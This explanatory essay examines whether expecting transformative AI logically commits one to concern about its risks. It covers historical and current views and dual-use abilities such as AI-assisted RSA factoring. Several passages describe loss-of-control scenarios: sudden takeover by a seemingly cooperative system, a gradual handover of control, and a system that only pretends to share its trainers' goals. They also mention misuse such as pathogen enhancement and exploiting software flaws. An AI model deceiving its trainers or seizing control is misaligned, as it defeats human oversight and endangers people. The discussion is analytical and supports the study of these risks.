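# Does expecting transformative AI commit you to worrying about its risks?

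## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Many researchers, company leaders and commentators expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become capable enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. According to a common argument, anyone who expects AI to become extremely capable must also take its dangers seriously, above all the danger that people will use it to do harm. The argument is conditional, so a person can accept it while doubting that AI will ever become that capable.

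Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was then moving from Google to the AI company Anthropic, stated the claim plainly in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). He hoped that sceptics, people worried about present-day harms and people who fear extinction could all agree that if AI models do become highly capable, things might go very badly. A sceptic should be able to accept this without giving up any doubts, just as someone certain that the Earth is round can still agree on what people ought to do if it turned out to be flat. Enthusiasts for technology make the claim too. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay written for a forum on technological progress, rejects both doom-laden pessimism and complacent optimism, arguing that new technologies create real risks and that these risks grow with our power.

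People use the claim to challenge two groups, one of which is optimists. In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), a talk to researchers who build such models, Carlini addressed listeners who find the risks fanciful. He cited benefits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could bring, including eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan, and asked those listeners to consider which benefits they expect. Someone who believes AI systems could double the human lifespan can't easily dismiss a danger merely because only a very capable system could cause it.

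The other group is the people who are not worried. If high expectations lead to concern, then anyone unconcerned must expect little of AI and ought to admit it. Some readily do. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport promised to start worrying about tyrannosaur paddocks once someone shows that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. His evidence was that the best coding models struggled to get beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true. Using the claim this way can be productive because it moves the argument from AI's dangers to its abilities, where evidence arrives faster. But this works only if the claim is true, and that also depends on how people will use the systems and how well they can control them.

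### The terms

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI passes by meeting any one of these descriptions:

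- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

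The definition requires a large change, which could be good or bad. Someone who expects transformative AI in this sense might expect cures for most diseases, or a state that watches everyone all the time. Capability optimism, the expectation that AI will become very capable, also leaves open whether the results will be good or bad. Carlini reports being excited by the technical prospects of language models and, for exactly that reason, pessimistic about their effects on society.

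*Defining unpacking transformative AI*, a paper on the concept's use in policy debates, found that some writers use "transformative AI" to mean a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean one on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it meant the larger change. This matters to the argument because someone who expects a change on the scale of electricity is committed to much less than someone who expects another industrial revolution.

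Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. The term describes what the systems can do, while "transformative" describes their effect on the world, and AI can be either one without the other. Karnofsky pointed out that AI might transform society through a few fields, such as scientific research, while lacking many human abilities. Conversely, powerful AI might change the world slowly if clinical trials, law or habit hold it back. Two related terms are also common in the literature. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, and superintelligence for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even all of humanity combined.

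We should also distinguish misuse from loss of control. Misuse, or dangerous use, is harm done by people who direct an AI system to a harmful end. The usual example is making a dangerous virus. Carlini notes that a specialist in biology could probably do this already, and that we rely on the training that gives specialists the skill to also teach them why they should not use it. A model that supplied the skill to anybody with access to a laboratory would give it to people who never had that training. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Amadori and colleagues describe routes to it that range from a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative to a gradual handover, in which AI replaces people across the economy and politics until nobody can take back control of the decisions.

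People understand the claim differently depending on which of these dangers they have in mind. Amadori and colleagues identify thinkers who expect superintelligence soon and expect its operators to keep it under control. These thinkers worry about what the operators could then do to everyone else, including disarming every rival state. *ASI existential risk* argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk, when the world may also be vulnerable to the technologies that a superintelligence would give humans.

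Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. It bears directly on loss of control but only indirectly on misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants will also help a user who wants to hurt people.

### What it means to be concerned

"Concerned about AI" can refer to a probability someone assigns, a judgement that the matter deserves attention, or support for a policy. People arguing about the claim often switch between these meanings.

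A probability is a number attached to an outcome. In March 2025, for example, Carlini estimated at least a 10% chance that unemployment in the United States would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. Assigning a probability to an outcome doesn't settle whether to spend time on it. Turing's contemporaries could reasonably have granted some chance of dangerous machines and continued with their other work.

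To decide whether a risk deserves attention, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, proposed weighing its probability, its severity, whether it would damage our ability to handle later risks, and what the person doing the weighing is especially well placed to do about it. On this account, a 1% chance of a catastrophe can deserve more attention than a 50% chance of a nuisance, and a risk may deserve some people's attention but not others'. For the purposes of the claim, risk concern is the judgement that serious harm from AI is likely enough and grave enough to deserve attention and effort now. It is much weaker than a doom forecast, the prediction that human extinction or permanent loss of human control is the likely or near-certain result.

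The claim is about paying attention to the risks, so someone can accept it without supporting a pause, a licence or a treaty. People who share a concern about the risks may favour different policies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in *ASI existential risk*, takes the existential risk seriously and therefore thinks it "might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further". Carlini does not go nearly that far, and would count it as a win if every reader agreed that the risks are real and then disagreed about what to do.

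### Turing, Wiener and Good

Some of the first people to expect thinking machines also wrote about the danger. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and so "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". The line is famous, but *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of Turing's remarks on machines, observes that the passage is aimed at intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, which makes it risky to read as a plain warning.

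*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another broadcast from the same year, in which Turing was more direct. Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than we do, and said that even if we kept it subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing concluded that this danger "can give us anxiety". But according to *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected such machines, if they came at all, within the next millennium.

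Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, asked why so few people were worried. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960) attributes this to the public's belief that machines are incapable of originality. On this view, a machine can produce only what someone put into it, so its maker can always correct it and there is nothing to fear. Wiener's counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

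Wiener's argument from ability to danger relies on two further claims, though. Machines act so fast that we may not understand what they are doing until it is too late to switch them off. They also pursue the purpose we gave them, which may differ from the one we had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that it should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival. In an early statement of the alignment problem, Wiener therefore advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that the goal we give it is the one we truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

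The statistician I. J. Good was far keener on the machines than Wiener was. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but added in the same sentence the condition that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

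Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the passage usually drop the second half. Good's full sentence contains both the benefit and the condition for getting it. It is more careful than the claim people now make, because Good argued only that the value of great ability depends on control, not that great ability leads to disaster. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1962) proposed that there should sooner or later be a single machine of this type, under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

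Turing's millennium has turned out to be far too long. Carlini reported in November 2025 that the best models had gone from 55% to 92% correct in about a year on GPQA, a test of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People without expertise get about 28%. Carlini could not tell then whether progress would stall, but it has continued. In late 2026 the strongest public models work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. People still do most of the world's paid work, so AI has not met the part of Karnofsky's test that concerns jobs. But an essay in the magazine Persuasion calls a comparison with the Industrial Revolution a conservative estimate of what is now under way, and current AI gives readers reason to take the "if" seriously.

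### Four combinations of expectation and concern

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, separates the question of whether AI will transform society from the question of whether the change will help or harm, and puts the transformation question first. Each answer can be high or low, which gives four combinations, and each combination has people who hold it.

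Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, expects transformative AI and is very worried about its risks. Amadori and colleagues cite his estimate, made with 95% confidence, that superhuman intelligence is 5 to 20 years away. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that uncertainty about the outcome is itself a reason for precaution, and that decision-makers still do not take the extreme risks seriously enough.

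*Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, says AI firms are a long way from building any system that could threaten humanity, so the problem is less pressing than alarmists believe. But it accepts the conditional claim that if the firms do head for general intelligence and then superintelligence, someone must eventually deal with the existential risk.

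Low expectations can also go with high concern. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Carlini quotes, calls a language model a "random text generator" and does not want anyone to connect it to anything that acts on the physical world. Bender worries about harm to people now, which does not depend on superintelligence. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that even a false belief in superintelligence could be dangerous, because a company convinced that humanity's fate rests on winning the race will care less about the damage it does on the way. These views are consistent with the claim, which does not imply that concern requires high expectations.

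The last of the four positions, high expectations with low concern, is the only one that conflicts with the claim. The investor Marc Andreessen holds it. Fisher and Severini report that he regards the people who warn about AI as either naive ideologues or opportunists, some of them chief executives who would profit from regulation that shuts out competitors. Hinton, who is worried about AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition and described himself as "mildly depressed". If optimists and pessimists differed only in disposition, Andreessen would not be making a mistake in reasoning. To show that he is making one, someone has to identify what a person in his position already believes, or ought to believe, in addition to expecting very capable AI.

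## Why concern does not follow by logic alone

Without its unstated assumptions, the argument that Andreessen has to answer is very short:

- Premise: AI will become very capable.
- Conclusion: Serious harm from AI is likely enough, and grave enough, to deserve attention and effort now.

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. To show that this one is invalid, we only need to describe a possible world in which AI is very capable and the conclusion is false. That world has to be safe for a reason. A world that escaped disaster by luck would not be a counterexample, because it would still have faced a serious risk, just as a drunk driver does even if he gets home unhurt.

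Much of the material for such a world comes from *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, and sketched how the world might look if each gap mattered. In one sketch, AI systems trade shares, make films, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast well, but they behave like someone doing a job. They never look for strange ways to reach their goals, whereas a system that consistently maximised a single measure would have a reason to seize anything that might raise it. In another sketch, developers train AI systems to have human-like goals and roughly succeed, so that a system's goals differ from any one person's by no more than people's goals differ from each other's.

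Grace's sketches cover only loss of control, so a full counterexample must also cover misuse. New plagues might turn out to be very hard to make even with expert help, and software companies might use AI to close security holes faster than attackers can find them. This scenario is logically consistent with AI being as capable as any optimist hopes, so the argument is invalid.

Such a world may not be likely, but it only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample. The same is true of another of Grace's sketches, in which most of the demand is for systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing any goal in the world, though the agents of late 2026 have already made that sketch look doubtful.

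### Four linking premises

Each thing that keeps the imagined world safe contradicts something that worried people tend to leave unsaid. Their argument needs four linking premises, one each about abilities, use, defences and stakes:

1. The abilities of very capable AI will include harmful ones.
2. Someone will turn those abilities to harm, or an AI system will do so itself.
3. Defences will not cancel the harm.
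4. The stakes are high enough for even a modest probability of harm to matter.

The conclusion follows once these premises are added. Bengio states the first three in one sentence, writing that AI systems could be highly dangerous if they can kill people and have that goal, unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

Few people would be certain of the premises about abilities, use and defences, and all three together are less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone might assign a 70% probability to the harmful abilities existing, 70% to harmful use if they exist, and 70% to the defences failing if that use occurs. The probability of all three is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. So a person can think every step is likely and still think the harm is unlikely. The argument includes the premise about stakes because concern doesn't require the harm to be more likely than not.

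To reject the premise about abilities, someone has to believe that AI will match skilled people at most cognitive work but not at the parts that could do great damage. Bengio finds this implausible because killing is an ability like others, which a system could learn or work out from its other skills. A better reason for doubt is that technologies terrible enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes this reply in its catalogue of arguments and counterarguments. The reply could be true, but it doesn't rule out lesser catastrophes, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI will soon make discoveries in biology that would otherwise have taken a century.

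The premise about use covers both people and AI systems, so rejecting it means showing that neither will do serious harm. AI Impacts points out that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make people highly likely to deploy it. The history of nuclear weapons since 1945 gives this some support, although only a few governments have ever had them. If millions of people can rent a dangerous ability, a very small proportion of malicious users is enough to do serious harm. Malice isn't always necessary, either. AI Impacts also describes the argument that people who broadly agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that most others would consider catastrophic. One reply in the catalogue is that this argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

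Rejecting the premise for AI systems means believing that training will bring their goals close enough to ours. Grace argues that the goals don't have to match perfectly, since people already live with others whose values differ from their own. But nobody knows how close the goals need to be, and Grace concedes that a system that only pretended to share its trainers' goals could have almost any goals. Bengio adds that a person could give an AI system a dangerous goal even if its training wasn't faulty.

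Someone who rejects the premise about defences expects defenders to counter every serious kind of attack in time. Bengio doubts that the AI systems of well-meaning people would reliably beat hostile ones merely by outnumbering them. Some weapons also favour whoever strikes first. For example, an attacker could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, leaving defenders to look for a cure while people died. People who saw no danger would also have little reason to build defences, so an optimist who expects good ones is relying on other people's concern, even if the optimist is right that the remaining risk is small.

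Critics attack the premise about stakes when they compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that because the possible loss is infinite, we should act as though God exists even if we think it improbable. According to the critics, people who worry about AI use extinction in the same way, as a loss so enormous that it makes up for a negligible probability. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not negligible and the losses don't have to be infinite, since many outcomes short of extinction would also be unacceptable. The comparison therefore works only for someone who already has good grounds for thinking the probability is tiny, and those grounds have to come from one of the other premises.

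An optimist needs to reject only one of the four, so expecting a lot from AI while worrying little about its risks is easier to defend than critics often suppose. But expecting AI to bring great benefits is not a reason to reject any of the four.

### Entailment, evidence and the burden of proof

People who say that concern about AI's risks "follows" from expecting transformative AI may mean that the expectation logically entails concern, that capability is evidence of danger, or that the burden of proof is now on optimists.

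Expecting transformative AI logically entails concern about its risks only if the definition of "capable" or "transformative" includes a linking premise. Karnofsky's test, for instance, counts AI as transformative if advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons drive the transition. Someone who expects that kind of transformation has already accepted the premise about abilities, though not the other three. But expecting AI to transform society by making scientific research much faster does not obviously involve accepting any of them.

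The evidential link is more modest. Let A stand for "AI becomes very capable" and H for "AI causes serious harm". Then A is evidence for H if

P(H | A) > P(H | not A),

which means that harm is more probable if AI becomes very capable than if it doesn't. For the gravest harms this is hard to dispute. Weak systems can't take control of a country or guide an amateur through the making of a new virus, so the probability of those outcomes without capable AI is close to zero. For other harms the inequality could run the other way. A more capable medical system should make fewer dangerous mistakes, and more capable defensive tools should stop more attacks.

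Even where the inequality holds, it doesn't determine how large the increase is. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand satisfies it, and so does a rise from 1% to 30%. An optimist can therefore accept that capability is evidence of danger and still think the danger is too small to worry about. Most of the serious disagreement is about the size of the increase, which depends on the linking premises.

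Bengio relies mainly on the burden of proof. He argues that if the basic case for danger is plausible and the stakes are very high, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He finds that most arguments for not worrying fall far short of this, and that many are only the intuitions of people who feel certain there is no danger. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna suggest that the people warning of AI catastrophe are the ones making an extraordinary claim and owe extraordinary evidence for it, according to *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of their book *The AI Con*. The reviewer replies that it is not extraordinary to suppose that very intelligent machines could pose serious threats.

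Both sides have a point, because they are addressing different people. For someone who doubts that AI will ever be very capable, the capability is the extraordinary part of the claim, and it is fair to ask for evidence of it. But a capability optimist already accepts that machines will outdo human experts, and so can't dismiss as science fiction the idea that such machines might be dangerous. The shift in the burden of proof therefore works best against capability optimists, the people the original argument is meant to challenge.

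If the demand for "very strong evidence" meant proof of safety, no new technology could meet it, so it would not distinguish AI from other technologies. It would be fairer to ask unconcerned optimists which premise linking transformative AI to concern they think is false, and what evidence they have against it.

### Is any very large change dangerous?

Another argument is that a large enough change is a risk even if nobody can say how it will go wrong. The premises are that AI will change almost everything, that most ways of changing almost everything are not good for people, and that the firms and governments driving the change pursue profit and power more than human welfare.

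*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues from two premises. The first is that AI is likely to bring more change in a short time than there has been since our species began. The second is that rapid, dramatic change is hard to steer precisely, especially when it involves a very new technology and many powerful parties with conflicting interests. It concludes that the change could be extremely bad for human flourishing. The essay doesn't estimate how likely this is, arguing that the possibility is enough reason for concern and that talk of precise probabilities of doom is distracting.

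The argument is hard to refute because it shows only that disaster is possible. That isn't enough to justify concern, since almost any large undertaking could end in disaster. The argument also needs the premise that good outcomes are a small share of the possible ones. This would be decisive if the outcome were chosen at random, but people influence it. They buy things that help them, abandon things that hurt them, and vote and sue when others won't stop, so the changes that last are partly the ones people wanted. AI Impacts gives the example of electricity. The world would be vastly different if it stopped producing electricity, yet nobody regards electricity companies as an existential risk.

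The industrial revolution is a harder case for both sides. Nobody planned it for the general good, and it brought child labour, smog and mechanised war as well as much longer lives. People did correct many of its harms, but it took them generations. If AI compresses a change of that size into a decade or two, the same corrections may come too late. AI Impacts lists this as a separate argument, on the grounds that people need time to make choices that are better than random and lose meaningful control when events move fast enough. It also gives a reply, that AI could speed up the ways in which people take part in decisions. Whether large changes are generally dangerous therefore matters less than whether people can correct the harms of this one quickly enough. The argument from large changes still needs linking premises, because this is the premise about defences applied to a whole society.

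Another version of the argument concludes that AI deserves attention without claiming that it is dangerous. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) argues that advanced AI will probably have an unusually large effect on the world and is therefore more likely than other developments to alter humanity's long-term course. Developments with larger effects are more worth influencing, other things being equal, and AI looks possible to influence, so it is especially worth trying to influence. An optimist could accept every step, because securing a huge benefit is as good a reason to try to influence AI as preventing a huge harm.

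The same page lists several weaknesses in this reasoning. It isn't clear what counts as one development, and a development looks bigger the more we include in it. Modern science, counted as a single development, is far bigger than a small change to an algorithm. The reasoning is also better at ruling out trivial matters, such as half an hour spent choosing jam, than at ranking two large ones, such as AI and the quality of public institutions.

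The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose version of the argument AI Impacts discusses, argued that work on AI safety is important only if there are feasible ways to improve AI's long-term effects. There may have been no such ways to improve the effects of the industrial revolution, even for someone who foresaw the factories in 1780. Richard Ngo, another researcher, guesses that AI is easier to influence than the industrial revolution was, because it will develop faster and so leave power in fewer hands during the transition. If Ngo is right, that concentration of power also makes misuse by the powerful more worrying.

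The argument from large changes gives someone who expects another industrial revolution a reason to pay attention, even if they have no view about viruses or rogue machines. But it supports only preparation that would help against unspecified trouble. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* calls for governments and companies that can respond sensibly to the unexpected, a deeper understanding of how AI systems work, and peace and the rule of law. Justifying a particular measure, such as controls on biological data, requires a more specific argument.

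### Running the inference backwards

The challenge that unworried people must expect little of AI is the contrapositive of the original claim, so it is exactly as strong. It can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, but not which belief to give up. An optimist with inconsistent beliefs might worry more or expect less of AI, and only evidence can settle which is right.

Arguing "I am not worried, so AI will be weak" is wishful reasoning. It bases a forecast about machines on a fact about the speaker, whose preferences don't affect how capable the machines will be. The argument would have some force only if the speaker's calm came from a careful study of what AI can do, and then the calm would add nothing to the evidence from that study.

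People rarely reason this openly, but Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes similar reasoning. Many left-wing writers dismiss language models as autocomplete, on the grounds that they only predict the next word. According to the article, this treats a description of how something works as proof that it doesn't matter. Carbon dioxide makes up just 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter, yet it warms the planet because its molecules absorb infrared radiation. The autocomplete description is also out of date, because developers now train models to produce answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

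Motives can distort judgement on every side. In Kumar, Themelis and colleagues' *Why smart people make weak arguments*, a group of academics and students argue that AI executives have persuaded themselves to believe their own forecasts, while writers, artists and professors whose work is under threat have lowered their standards for arguments against AI. The group adds that having a motive, such as threatened work or shares to sell, doesn't make either side wrong.

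Bender rejects the accusation of wishful thinking. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), she answers an AI company's chief executive who had called scepticism about AI a form of denial, and she objects that the label is a way to dismiss opponents without hearing them. She writes that people like her are not afraid or ill-informed, but reject the assumption that AI is inevitable and want to direct attention to the harm done in its name. She is right as far as the contrapositive goes, because she is very worried and so does not infer from a lack of worry that AI is weak. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, she told a Seattle television station that regulators should attend to the harm AI is already doing to the environment, workers, education and health care, as KIRO 7 reported in *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026).

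Her position also shows that someone can worry about AI without expecting it to become very capable, since there are good reasons to worry about systems that work badly. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, give the example of a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose views the government dislikes. The software will certainly flag some of the wrong people, but they argue that if the aim is to frighten people into silence, these errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Police facial recognition does similar damage when it misidentifies people, which happens more often to Black people than to white people. Better software would not necessarily make these uses less dangerous.

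Blix and Glimmer also show how critics can expect little of AI's quality and still worry seriously about what it will do to jobs. An employer may accept worse work if it is cheap enough, as buyers of fast fashion and flat-pack furniture do. The threat of replacement can also hold wages down, whether or not the replacement would be any good. This answers the complaint by the reviewer of *The AI Con* that AI can't be both useless and able to replace writers. Low expectations are much harder to combine with a fear of extinction, since that fear depends on very capable systems.

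### Does talk of risk inflate AI's abilities?

Some critics object to even asking what would follow if AI became extremely capable. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings, which advertises the product. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta's supposed "mind-control ray". Meta benefits when investors believe its technology can make people buy almost anything, so a critic who denounces that power as real helps Meta convince them.

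Bender applies the same reasoning to AI. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that people who predict AI will kill everyone and people who predict it will solve every problem are telling the same story. Both present all-powerful machines as inevitable and imminent, and both leave the public thinking that the companies have a supertechnology worth buying soon. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call the two groups sides of the same coin. When Senator Bernie Sanders warned of existential danger from AI in late 2025, Muldowney's *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (2025) classed the warning as boosterism. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour goes further, arguing that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their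 work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment.

This is partly plausible, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, and outsiders should discount what it says accordingly. But the theory fits some people better than others. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which is sympathetic to Bender, mentions that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 while accusing its leaders and OpenAI's of gambling with people's lives. Someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to do either. The article explains this by saying that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That may account for sincere warnings, but it is no longer the claim that the warnings are a sales technique, and it assumes that the belief is a myth, which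 is the point in dispute.

The objection also doesn't refute the claim, which is conditional. Bender could accept it and still deny that AI will ever become extremely capable. She might answer that repeating the claim in public makes extremely capable AI sound more likely than it is, and draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Both worries are reasonable, but neither affects whether the claim is true. People have asked Bengio to stop discussing catastrophe because it might distract from present harms. He replies that nobody tells campaigners to stop talking about climate change in case it distracts from child labour. He adds that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms both want governments to regulate AI, and would do better as allies.

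Bender's deeper objection is that the condition itself makes little sense. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article, she argues that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in the 1950s to group assorted research problems for a funding proposal, and people now apply it to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation and much else. She writes that using one name for all of these creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes.

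This is a fair warning about imprecise language and a good reason to define capability by what a particular system can do. But it no longer describes current AI, because a single general-purpose model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. AI can also advance without an agreed definition of intelligence, just as things explode even though, as the reviewer of *The AI Con* remarks, an explosion is hard to define precisely.

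Dislike of AI runs through much of the criticism. People may have excellent reasons to dislike a technology, including how companies build it and who profits from it, but none of those reasons is evidence that it is weak. Transformer points out that disliking AI is different from ignoring it, and that people who ignore it are in no position to do anything about it. In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, the journalist Jesse Singal, who describes himself as a sceptical daily user, reports that an AI model edits his work competently in seconds, and he knows the trade well enough to judge. One writer's experience proves little about what AI will do to society, but it is better evidence of AI's ability than a company's sales pitch or a critic's distaste for that pitch.

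## How abilities that bring benefits also serve harmful uses

The argument about dangerous uses depends mostly on the first linking premise, that very capable AI will have some harmful abilities. One way to test this premise is to take a forecast of AI's benefits, identify the abilities it depends on, and ask how else people could use them. This test is fair to optimists because it uses only abilities they already expect. Abilities that serve both helpful and harmful ends are called dual-use.

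### What a forecast of great benefits takes for granted

The benefits Carlini presented to his audience come from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. The essay describes what could happen in the five to ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, if everything goes right. Amodei's definition of "powerful" requires more than skill at most cognitive work. He means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and can operate laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

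Amodei expects such a system to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. To Amodei this suggests that the field has been short of ingenuity, which AI could supply, and he guesses the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

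Amodei's forecast depends on AI doing more than analysing data that people have collected. He says the most common misconception about his view is that AI would only analyse data. He means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents methods, and gets the work done by controlling robots or by directing people as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Several of these abilities could clearly also be used to cause harm.

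| Ability | What Amodei expects from it | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding infection and immunity | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Show which changes would make a pathogen more dangerous |
| Directing laboratory work | Much faster experiments | Guide people who could not do the work alone |
| Writing and understanding complex software | Difficult programs built from scratch | Find and exploit flaws in other people's programs |
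| Understanding what moves a particular person | An AI coach, and better treatment of mental illness | Manipulate that person |
| Working for weeks without supervision, in many copies | Many research projects at once | Give a small group the labour of a large organisation |

The last row may matter most. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that misuses of AI share a pattern in which AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. They open by claiming that more capable systems create larger risks, but they note that the rising curve shown with this claim is only illustrative, so the claim needs evidence from particular fields.

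Some useful abilities have no harmful counterpart. It is hard to see how anyone could do much damage with a better way of measuring whether a cancer drug adds three months of life, for example. An optimist who expected only such benefits could reject the premise that beneficial abilities also serve harmful uses. Amodei can't, because his forecast depends on understanding living things well enough to change them at will, and he doesn't try to. He describes the risks as the only thing standing between us and a very good future, and he later wrote an essay about the dangers, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

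### Finding flaws in software and codes

In computer security, the helpful and harmful uses are almost the same activity. A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the programmers did not intend. Someone who wants to repair a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it must both find it by the same reading and testing, and both may want to prove that it can be exploited, but they tell different people about it.

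Cryptographers have long attacked encryption systems to help the people defending them. The RSA system, which dates from 1977, protects data with a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the data. In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such numbers and challenged people to factor them. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored one of 829 bits, using the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on a single powerful processor core. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, explained that people need regular records like this to decide how long keys should be.

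That record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. The company's Devin agents helped to write and tune the code, adjust the settings and organise the computation, according to Lu's technical account, which Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises. Some days before that account appeared, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* had at first reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI. The main computation took about two weeks, and Lu put the whole project's cost at roughly $414,000. The most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what the best publicly known methods would have needed.

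Later that month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, reached 896 bits. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, Anthropic's model Claude helped adapt the same open-source program, CADO-NFS, to run on graphics processors. The computation took ten days on up to 2,048 of them.

The agents set both records through skilled engineering on a factoring method that specialists already understood, without finding a new one. The 2,048-bit keys in general use today remain far out of reach, because the difficulty rises steeply with length. The records are therefore poor evidence that AI is about to break the internet's encryption, but they better support the premise about abilities, which requires only that the same skill serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Weis pointed out that 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use, are becoming vulnerable to anyone with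 computing power on the scale of a large data centre. An attacker with that much computing power would want the kind of engineering that the agents did.

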